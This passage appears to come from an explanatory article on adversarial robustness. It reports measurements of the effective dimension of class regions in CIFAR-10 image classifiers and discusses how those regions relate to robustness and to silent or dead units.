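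effective dimension = (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²)

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, the result is 10. The result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class region fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to all the class regions.

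Among the 18 networks tested, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust had regions with an effective dimension of about 250. Most samples looked like noise. Some were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but only in the most robust networks and for the classes with the lowest dimension.

High dimension alone does not put a region within an attacker's reach. In a simplified model that treats the regions as ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. That is still a distance of about 7, while changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7. In the real networks with the highest dimensions, the distance fell close to zero. But the measured dimension is not independent of the distance, because when a region is very close to the random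 starting points, the search hardly moves and the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise.

This account implies nothing about silent units, so it is compatible with any form of the hypothesis. Dead units, unused input directions and superposition could each make a class region larger. Researchers could test for a link to the dead-unit form by deleting a network's dead units and sampling the regions again. If those units are an important cause, the regions should shrink or move further from ordinary images.
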